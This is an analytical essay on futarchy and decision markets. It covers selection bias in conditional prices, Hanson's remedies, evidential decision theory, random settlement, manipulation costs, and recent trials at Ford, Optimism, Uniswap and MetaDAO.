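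The experiment confirmed Dynomight's prediction about prices, but it didn't lead to a bad decision. Once B's nature was public, the closing prices were accurate. Waiting for the reveal also gives the organiser a better chance of heads than flipping A straight away: 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%, if nobody makes a mistake. The early prices could harm only someone who acted on them before the reveal. With these coins the harm would be small, a 59% chance of heads instead of 60%. It would be larger if B had only a 10% chance of being the coin that always lands heads. If the wrong coin ended up with the higher price 5% of the time, B would still trade at 68 cents before the reveal, and someone who acted on that price would give up a 60% chance of heads for a 10% chance.

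Dynomight then designed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, he ends the market at once and flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, he reveals what B is. On any other number, nothing happens. Before either event, each is equally likely to come first. Suppose B has the higher price. If the market ends first, he flips B. If the reveal comes first, he flips B only if it always lands heads. So:

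P(B flipped) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795

P(B flipped and heads) = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.59

The price of B is 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents, which is higher than A's 60 cents. If the market ends before the reveal, he flips the worse coin. The same calculation gives 62 cents for a coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads, so this market could lead him to flip a coin that is 15 percentage points less likely to land heads than A.

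*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* agrees that the two-coin market doesn't work properly but denies that this is a fundamental flaw in futarchy. It compares the problem to gerrymandering. If 60% of voters support one party, someone can still draw ten districts so that the other party wins six of them, yet we don't usually conclude that elections are worthless. The two-coin market also relies on unusual features, such as exact odds that everybody knows and a secret that is certain to come out before the market closes.

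The bias can arise whenever traders expect the decision-maker to learn something relevant after they bet, as when a board orders a report before its next meeting. The comparison is fair as far as the artificial numbers go, but the bias doesn't require exact odds or a scheduled reveal.

In another experiment on Manifold, traders used decision markets to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who committed to each move before the market on it opened. The traders won the best-of-seven match 4–3. A player who chose at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is very weak evidence of how well decision markets work.

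### A theorem about payouts

Dynomight proves that no payment formula can make traders bid what they really believe in every case if bets are cancelled whenever the final price is too low. Let x be what a trader pays, Y the final market price and Z the result, which is 1 if the coin would land heads when flipped and 0 if it wouldn't. The payout can be any function f(x, Y, Z), except that the trader gets x back if Y is below some threshold c.

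Now consider two traders with the following beliefs:

- They agree on the probability that the final price will be below c, and this probability is above zero.
- They agree completely about how likely each combination of price and result is if the final price is c or more.
- They disagree about the chance of heads if the final price is below c.

Each trader's expected payout is:

E[f] = x · P(Y < c) + E[f(x, Y, Z) | Y ≥ c] · P(Y ≥ c)

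Their disagreement doesn't appear in this expression, so both should be willing to pay the same amount, whatever f is. Suppose both think the price is equally likely to finish above or below the threshold, and that the chance of heads is 60% if it finishes above. If it finishes below, the first trader puts the chance at 20% and the second at 40%. Overall, the first thinks the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads and the second thinks it has a 50% chance, so the same bid can't honestly report both beliefs.

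Dynomight's first version of the proof required the traders to agree only on the *average* result when the price is high. A reader, Baram Sosis, noticed that f might depend on more than the average, so Dynomight strengthened the assumption. The proof resembles the argument by Chen and colleagues that a decider can't reward honesty about an option she is certain not to take, since in both cases people disagree only about something that will never affect their pay.

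One commenter objected that futarchy doesn't use a fixed threshold. With two options, the threshold for each market's price is the other market's price. Dynomight replied that the threshold could vary at random and the same proof should still work. The commenter also objected that the prices don't need to be honest, as long as the best option has the highest one. The theorem doesn't rule that out, because it concerns what people bid and not which option wins. Dynomight has to rely on examples, such as the two coins, to show that the wrong option can win. The theorem also doesn't rule out honest prices under extra assumptions, and Hanson's reply in effect proposes some.

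### Deciding before anyone learns more

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both of the two-coin markets give biased prices and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on them. In his analysis, the bias always comes from the same sequence of events:

1. Traders set the prices.
2. New information comes out that may influence the decision.
3. Someone makes the decision.

Hanson argues that deciders can usually avoid this sequence. They can announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand and use the prices from just before it, so that no new information can come out in between. They can also reveal what they know, or let people with inside information trade, so that the prices already reflect it. He also suggests measuring the prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before that period begins, so that anyone with news has a reason to trade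 on it by then. He has recommended most of this since at least 2006, and he dates his first discussion of the problem to a talk in October 1999. Making some decisions at random would also work, but it has a drawback.

A decider who doesn't know when she will want to decide can treat waiting as an option. In the version with daily draws, the organiser could open a new market before each possible decision, with three choices: flip A, flip B, or wait. A bet on B would then stand only if he flipped B immediately, before learning anything more, so it would be worth 59 cents. A bet on A would be worth 60 cents. If the reveal is bound to come eventually, a bet on waiting would be worth about 84 cents, because the later information would raise the price of waiting instead of inflating the price of B. Waiting is the right choice and would have the highest price. If he had to choose immediately, A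 would have the higher price of the two remaining options.

These remedies have mixed results in the chief executive example. If the board might commission a report before it decides, "commission the report" can be one of the options. The spiteful owner is harder to deal with. If traders knew his intentions, the prices would be $65 and $60, or $105 and $100, and either pair would correctly show that dismissing her adds $5. But he has every reason to hide his intentions, and if he traded on them for profit, he would move the prices in a way that might give him away. Letting deciders trade also gives them a new motive to choose whichever option makes their bets pay. Hanson's condition is therefore easiest to meet when the missing information is a fact about the world that somebody is willing to sell, and hardest when it is the decider's own character.

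This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if a trader is unsure whether the final price will reach the threshold and thinks that price will tell her something about the result. If the decision follows immediately and she makes the last trade, she already knows the final price. Her bet is then either cancelled or an ordinary bet on the result, so she has no reason to bid anything except what she believes. Dynomight grants this in a reply to a commenter, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid. That would defeat the purpose of a market, which is to let people learn from each other's trades.

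So Hanson's remedy confines the problem to prices set before the final moments, and nobody needs to use those prices. The remedy largely works for the scanned coin and both two-coin markets, where the trouble comes from a scan or an announcement that may come between the bets and the decision. It works less well when the new information is other traders' knowledge and arrives through the trading itself, because a trader who bids even a few minutes before the close is betting before some of that information is out.

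### Whether decision markets are evidential

According to *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Newcomb's problem shows why someone might say so. Suppose you let traders bet on how much you will win, with one market for taking the opaque box and another for taking both. The traders know the predictor is right 99% of the time. A causal decision theorist who thought the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty might value the two choices at $500,000 and $501,000. But if she sold contracts on the opaque box for $500,000, she would lose an average of $490,000 per contract when you took only that box. Competition would push the prices to $990,000 and $11,000, the values an evidentialist assigns, and if you followed the prices you would take one box.

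Anders_H draws the same connection in a 2015 post and treats it as a reason to reject the markets, on the grounds that evidential decision theory is simply wrong. Dynomight is more hesitant and lists Oesterheld's article among earlier discussions of "the same (similar?) point".

An evidentialist who had to flip a coin before the reveal would choose A. She would know that her decision wasn't based on any information about B, so for her the probability of heads given that she flips B is 59%. The 90% price is for a flip that somebody will make after learning more, and evidentialists and causalists would agree that it is a poor guide to what to do now.

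The spiteful owner likewise knows his own motives, so he learns nothing new about them by dismissing the chief executive, just as the smoker in the tickle defence who has noticed her craving learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Whichever kind of owner he is, his own conditional expectations favour the dismissal by $5. The market prices differ from his expectations because the traders don't know his motives. The prices are the traders' conditional probabilities, and under evidential decision theory a decider should use her own.

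If Hanson's remedies work, the traders know everything relevant that the decider knows, and the prices match what an evidentialist in her position would believe. In most decisions a causalist could then accept the prices too, since the two theories disagree only if the act is still evidence about something it doesn't affect. In Newcomb's problem, the act is still evidence about what is in the opaque box. Changing the timing doesn't help, because the traders already know everything relevant that the decider knows.

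Hanson doesn't take a side. When Dynomight asked whether he thought prices would converge to the causal probability, Hanson replied in the comments that they would converge to whichever conditional estimate was most profitable, and that this was the one to use for decisions. Both camps can accept this advice for the board and the coins, once nobody is withholding information. For Newcomb's boxes, the most profitable estimates are $990,000 and $11,000, and a causalist would refuse to choose by them.

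## Markets that decide, and the use of random decisions

An option's price is misleading when the decider acts on something the traders don't know. One way to prevent this is to let the market decide directly, which Hanson advises where possible. Spiteful owners and well-informed boards then have no say, and the choice seems to carry no information that the traders lack. One critic of futarchy replies that traders can create a confounder themselves by sharing a belief about what approval means.

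### A monument to prosperity

The critic imagines a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, as a monument to prosperity. The traders know it would bring in less than it cost, but they also believe that a country wastes money on monuments only when its economy is strong. A bet that stands only if the market approves the bull is therefore partly a bet on a strong economy.

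Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the monument costs 2 either way. The market approves it 80% of the time in good times and 20% of the time in bad times. Approval then raises the probability of good times to 80%, and rejection lowers it to 20%:

Expected welfare given approval = 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 48 = 88

Expected welfare given rejection = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

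Approval looks 28 points better, although building the monument loses 2. The other 30 points come from what approval reveals about the economy.

The same kind of belief can lead a market to reject a useful policy. Suppose a bailout would add 10 to welfare in bad times and subtract 2 in good times, for an average gain of 4. If the market approves bailouts 80% of the time in bad times and 20% of the time in good times, expected welfare is 67.6 given approval and 90 given rejection. Even traders who think the bailout would help will price welfare 22.4 points lower given approval than given rejection, because they take approval as a sign that a crisis is coming.

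The critic argues that nobody can profit by correcting such a belief. A trader who sold approval contracts at 80, because she knew the monument was a waste, would lose 8 on average whenever the sale stood. Economists call this a *sunspot equilibrium*, in which a belief with no basis of its own comes true because everyone acts on it. The content of the belief is arbitrary, since if traders thought that only desperate governments built monuments, approval would be a bad sign and the market would reject the bull.

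Some traders would even benefit from the belief about monuments, while the public would pay for the bull. Suppose a trader learns that bad times are coming. If approval had nothing to do with the economy, a bet on low welfare in either market would have an even chance of being refunded. With the belief in place, she can bet in the rejection market, where her bet will stand 80% of the time, and so make better use of her money.

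### Whether the belief can sustain itself

This calculation takes the 80% and the 20% as given. If the decision depends only on prices, those rates have to come from the prices, and prices of 88 for approval and 60 for rejection will lead to the monument's approval every time. Approval would then be no evidence about the economy, so the approval contract would be worth 73, the average of 98 and 48.

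Approval can be evidence about the economy only if the final prices differ between good times and bad. They could differ if some traders know how the economy is doing and their trades move the prices. But other traders can see those prices. If the prices reveal that times are good, approval is worth 98 and rejection 100. If they reveal that times are bad, approval is worth 48 and rejection 50. The market rejects the monument in both cases, so the belief that approval is evidence can't be right if prices fully reveal the state of the economy.

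Prices might reveal it only in part. The critic's formula gives these results if the market still approves the monument 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad:

| Probability of good times | Price given approval | Price given rejection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.0 | 60.0 | +28.0 |
| 90% | 96.6 | 84.6 | +12.0 |
| 99% | 97.9 | 98.1 | −0.2 |

The monument wins unless traders are about 99% sure which times they are in. The critic concludes that the bias is worst when information is scattered, which is when a market should be most useful.

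However, the table assumes that traders will learn something from the market's choice that they can't already see in the prices. That is reasonable a week before the decision, when more news may arrive. Just before the close, which is when Hanson wants to read the prices, approval depends only on numbers that everyone can see. A trader may still be very unsure about the economy, but she won't learn anything more about it when the market approves the bull.

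This gives traders a reason to price the option that is about to win accurately, but not the other option. Suppose everyone expects the market to approve the bull monument. The approval contract trades at 73. The rejection contract trades at 60, because traders think the market would reject the monument only if somebody had discovered that the economy was in trouble. The market approves the monument and refunds every bet on the rejection contract, so nobody loses money by mispricing that contract.

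A reader of Dynomight's post on futarchy pointed out why this might not last. A trader learns nothing from a decision that her own trades caused. Suppose she buys rejection contracts until their price rises from 60 to 74, paying about 67 on average. If the market then rejects the monument because of her purchases rather than bad news, her contracts are worth 75, and she makes about 8 on each. If other traders push the price back down, she gets a refund.

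The same reader gave the example of a market in cancer treatments, one of which is to amputate the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that scans will show this to be the best treatment. The contract might trade at a high price even though everyone expects a refund. But anyone who saw that amputation was about to be chosen without such a scan would sell, so a misleading price for an unlikely option need not lead to the wrong choice.

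The trader who buys rejection contracts takes a risk, because the people selling to her may know more than she does. If they know that times are bad, the contracts she bought for 67 are worth 50. With these numbers, she should stay out if she thinks the chance of this is more than about one in three. She also needs enough money to move the price past the tipping point. So a belief like the one about monuments could persist in a thin market, or in one where traders all suspect each other of knowing more. The critic expects this to be the normal result of futarchy, but would have to show that traders can't or won't test the belief. The formula doesn't show this, because it takes as given the approval rates that need explaining.

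### Deciding some cases by coin toss

Random decisions remove confounding in a medical trial, but making a small share of a market's decisions at random removes little of it. Suppose that in 5% of cases, chosen at random after trading closes, a coin toss decides whether to build the monument, and that all bets on the option taken stand. The chance of approval in good times is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 78.5%, and in bad times it is 21.5%. Expected welfare is 87.25 given approval and 60.75 given rejection. The difference falls only from 28 to 26.5, because traders still know that the market probably made the decision. The coin would have to decide more than 93% of cases before expected welfare was higher given rejection.

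The result changes if bets stand *only* when the coin decided. Good times are then equally likely whichever way the coin lands, so the approval contract is worth 73 and the rejection contract 75. The difference of 2 is the true cost of the monument. Hanson described a version of this in 2006, in which the decider rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to choose the policy. The relevant prices are for bets that stand only after a double one, which has a 1 in 36 chance.

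Chen and colleagues propose dividing each payment by the probability of the option taken, which would give the same prices without refunding the bets on that option. But if a coin decided 5% of cases, the less favoured option would have a 2.5% chance of being taken, so this method would multiply gains and losses on it by 40.

The critic objects that traders will again price in the market's influence if anyone acts on the prices in the other 95% of cases. This seems wrong for a trader who only wants to profit from her bets. She gets a refund in those cases whatever the decider does, so those cases give her no reason to move away from 73 and 75. The critic's wider claim, that no system of payment can both reward causal knowledge and let people act on it, is therefore too strong. The scheme does have two drawbacks.

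One problem is that most bets are called off, so they tie up traders' money without earning anything. Suppose the approval contract trades at 71 when it should trade at 73. A trader who buys it makes 2.8% if her bet stands, but the chance of that is only 2.5%, so her average return is 0.07%, less than a week's interest at 4% a year.

Dynomight suggested in 2022 that an organiser could gather a hundred proposals for randomised trials, run a randomly chosen 5% of them and use the market prices as advice about the rest. Readers of a later post noted that this approach also makes trading cheaper. If an organiser announces that she will cancel all but one of 1,000 markets, traders can use the same money in all of them, since they can lose it only once. Random selection largely solves the problem for an organisation with many similar decisions, but not for one that faces a single large decision.

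The other cost is that manipulation becomes cheap. The critic imagines two firms competing for a government contract. The worse firm has more money, and bids up the price of the option that would give it the contract. The coin decides 1% of the time. In the other cases, officials refund the bets and choose the option with the higher price 80% of the time. The firm's bets stand 0.5% of the time, while its bidding wins it the contract in 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2%, of all cases. If B is the value of the contract and L is what the firm loses when its bets stand, it comes out ahead as long as:

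0.005 × L < 0.792 × B

It can therefore risk about 158 times the value of the contract. Raising the share of decisions made by coin toss makes manipulation more expensive:

| Share decided by coin toss | Most the firm can afford to risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 158 times the contract's value |
| 5% | 30 times |
| 20% | 6.4 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times |

These figures are too high for a normal contractor, who must spend most of the money on the work. If a tenth of the contract's value is profit, the firm can risk about 16 times the contract's value at the 1% rate. That is still a lot of money to spend on misleading officials, and honest traders have little reason to bet against the firm when their own bets stand only once in 200 cases.

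Manipulation can also be profitable when prices decide and bets stand whenever their condition is met. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes someone who asks an organisation for $1 million for useless consulting. The organisation's tokens would be worth $0.98 if it paid and $1.00 if it refused, and the proposal passes only if the token price conditional on payment reaches $1.02. The proposer must then overpay by 4 cents for every token that others sell at that price. If they sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on the trades but still gains $600,000 overall. Many holders won't sell, even though they dislike the proposal, because they want to keep their stake in the organisation. If a coin toss decided 1% of cases and bets stood only in those cases, the proposer's expected loss on the trades would drop from $400,000 to $2,000.

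How much manipulation matters depends on who trades against the manipulator. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, cite Hanson and Oprea's argument that the chance to profit from a manipulator gives others a reason to become informed. They also cite two laboratory studies. One found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate, and the other found that their effect depended on how the traders' information was related. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* rejects Hanson's view that manipulation is not a problem, citing a study run on Manifold. It accepts that manipulators lose money over time but expects the correction to be slow. Refunding most bets would delay those losses further.

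*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* still recommends random settlement to correct selection bias, and recommends that human reviewers block abusive proposals. It acknowledges that these reviewers could let their own bad proposals through. A reader argued in the comments that selection bias can also protect an organisation. If a proposal to loot the treasury passes, that is evidence that such proposals can pass, so traders should mark the tokens down by much more than the sum at stake, which makes the proposal less likely to pass. The author agreed, but replied that this works only if the weakness is likely to last. Random settlement would also weaken the protection, because a proposal that passes by coin toss is not evidence that the organisation's defences are weak.

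### Rejecting approved changes at random

Hanson has suggested that a futarchy could randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. This should be less harmful than randomly adopting policies the market has rejected, which could be very harmful, because dropping an approved change just leaves things as they are. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but accepts that estimates of what happens with one might still be biased.

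If all bets on the option taken stand, the proposal barely helps with the monument. The market now approves it 76% of the time in good times and 19% in bad times. The price given approval is still 88, and the price given rejection rises only from 60 to 61.4, because the market still makes most of the rejections itself. A reader asked whether the bets would need to be conditional on the *random* rejection. They would, and the proposal then works well. Random rejections come from the same mix of cases as approvals, 80% of them in good times, so a bet that stands only after a random rejection is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. As estimates of welfare in general, both prices are too high by the same amount, so the difference between them correctly shows that the monument lowers welfare by 2.

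The amended scheme can expose a harmful change that the market is inclined to accept, but it can't correct the market for rejecting a useful one. If the market rejects the bailout because approval would look like bad news, the scheme never adopts the bailout at random, so the market's price for that option is never tested. It also isn't always clear which option is the change. The critic notes that rejecting a stimulus package in a crisis amounts to adopting a bold policy of letting firms fail.

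Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, compared random and fixed decision rules in a simulated bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards it doesn't know. They split the clues about the best action among several learning programs. Each program in turn revised a shared forecast for every action, and a decider then used the final forecast to choose an action. When the decider chose partly at random and divided the programs' scores by the probability of the action taken, the programs soon learned to report accurately, and they learned as efficiently as a single program that had all the clues. When the decider always took the action with the best forecast, the programs learned to manipulate it, but its decisions were still often surprisingly good. These results support the theory about incentives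 and suggest that dishonest forecasts don't always lead to bad choices. Unlike the contractor, however, the programs had no outside interest in which action the decider took.

### Ford's markets in car features

The critic's main evidence from a real company is Ford, which let employees trade on whether possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts priced below about 70 cents on the dollar were much too expensive. Trading started at 50 cents, and features whose contracts fell below that price never reached the required level. The critic suspects decision selection bias. An employee who thought a vacuum cleaner was a silly idea might have reasoned that if Ford paid to test it, perhaps the idea was better than it looked.

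This is weak evidence, partly because it isn't clear that the bets were conditional. In the 2013 version of their study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote that Ford eventually showed every feature to focus groups and never cancelled a trade. If so, Ford did not select which features to test, and traders could learn nothing about a feature from the fact that it was tested. In the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), they added that some features had apparently not gone to customers, and that Ford may have cancelled those trades instead of paying zero. If it did, the data count some refunds as failures, which would make accurate prices look too high.

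Selection bias also fits the findings less well than ordinary optimism does. It raises the price of a contract to the probability of success *given a test*, so the features Ford tested should have succeeded about as often as their prices implied. Google's internal markets were optimistic too, though most were on whether the company would meet its goals and gave no refunds. Ford's traders also had little reason to be careful, since the prizes were a few $100 gift certificates and the average participant made only ten trades.

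### Grants and company decisions since 2025

Blockchain organisations have gone further than Ford and let markets allocate money. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network and funds projects on related networks, held a contest between a play-money market and its usual Grants Council. Each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The aim was to increase, over 84 days, the value of users' deposits with the projects.

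According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, deposits grew by about $32.5 million more among the market's choices than among the council's. Two projects were on both lists. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the market chose and the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market chose the two best performers but also the worst. Its 430 forecasters predicted gains totalling about $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million. Play money may explain some of the overestimate, because forecasters could inflate a forecast to help a favourite project win without risking real money.

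A council member objected that the comparison was unfair because the council had seen only a list of names, with no plans for the grants. Optimism's representative answered that the council had been free to run its normal process. Another critic, in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, argued that deposits are a poor measure of whether a grant did any good, and that Balancer & Beets had scored badly with the council because it used its tokens inefficiently. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson recommends using one standard measure of success for nearly all big decisions. This makes it more important to choose a good measure.

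The contest also had a more basic flaw, because forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant but not without one. A market like this favours projects that are growing anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* looked for the effect of the grants by comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff. The projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical prices, so which of them got a grant was nearly a matter of chance. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, a real effect would have been hard to detect.

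In a July 2025 trial, the Uniswap Foundation used real-money markets to decide which of four lending services would receive a $100,000 grant. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days. Each service had one market forecasting its deposits with the grant and another forecasting them without it. The grant went to Morpho, which had the largest difference between the two forecasts. Morpho then averaged $207 million in deposits over 30 days, 11.8% more than forecast. This result tests only the forecast for Morpho with the grant. Nobody knows what deposits Morpho would have had without the grant, or what the other three would have had with it, so the trial can't show whether the grant went to the service whose deposits it would increase most. Geer also warns that such markets need better protection against bias from insiders.

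*The Beauty of Futarchy* (Christopher, 2025) calls MetaDAO the flagship futarchy platform. MetaDAO lets markets decide proposals by their effect on the price of an organisation's token. Even the critic who used the bronze bull example thinks futarchy may suit such organisations. A token's price depends largely on how confident people are in it, so if approving a monument makes them more confident, the approval itself raises the price.

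Some of MetaDAO's decisions were easy for a market. In October 2025, traders rejected a plan to sell new tokens to two venture capital firms for $6 million, as The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports. At a discount of roughly 30%, the firms would have received tokens worth about $8.6 million. Existing holders could see what they stood to lose without any special knowledge of the firms.

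A harder case followed in March 2026, when holders of Ranger Finance's token proposed to liquidate its treasury, accusing the company of misstating its 2025 revenue. After three days of trading, the market approved the liquidation, which released $5.04 million for distribution, according to SolanaFloor. Supporters said that futarchy had protected investors, while opponents said it had let uninformed people destroy value. When Ranger later shut down, its head, Williams, partly blamed the liquidation for upsetting its plans for staff, suppliers and growth (SolanaFloor, 2026). Williams also blamed losses from an attack on another service, Drift.

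Ranger's closure doesn't show that the market was wrong, since holders cared whether they would get more from the treasury than their tokens would otherwise have been worth. Selection bias probably didn't cause the liquidation. A bet on liquidation paid a share of a nearly fixed sum, whatever the revenue really was. A bet on keeping the company going counted only if traders ended up trusting the company, and that condition would have raised the bet's price and made liquidation less likely.

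Large holders may be a more immediate problem than selection bias. In a 2026 buyout through MetaDAO, the group behind the proposal already held a supermajority of the tokens and offered the remaining holders $0.15 per token. Solana Compass reports that the size of this stake discouraged opponents from contesting the deal. When nobody is willing to trade against a price, it reflects what the largest holder wants and may be a poor guide to what the proposal would do.
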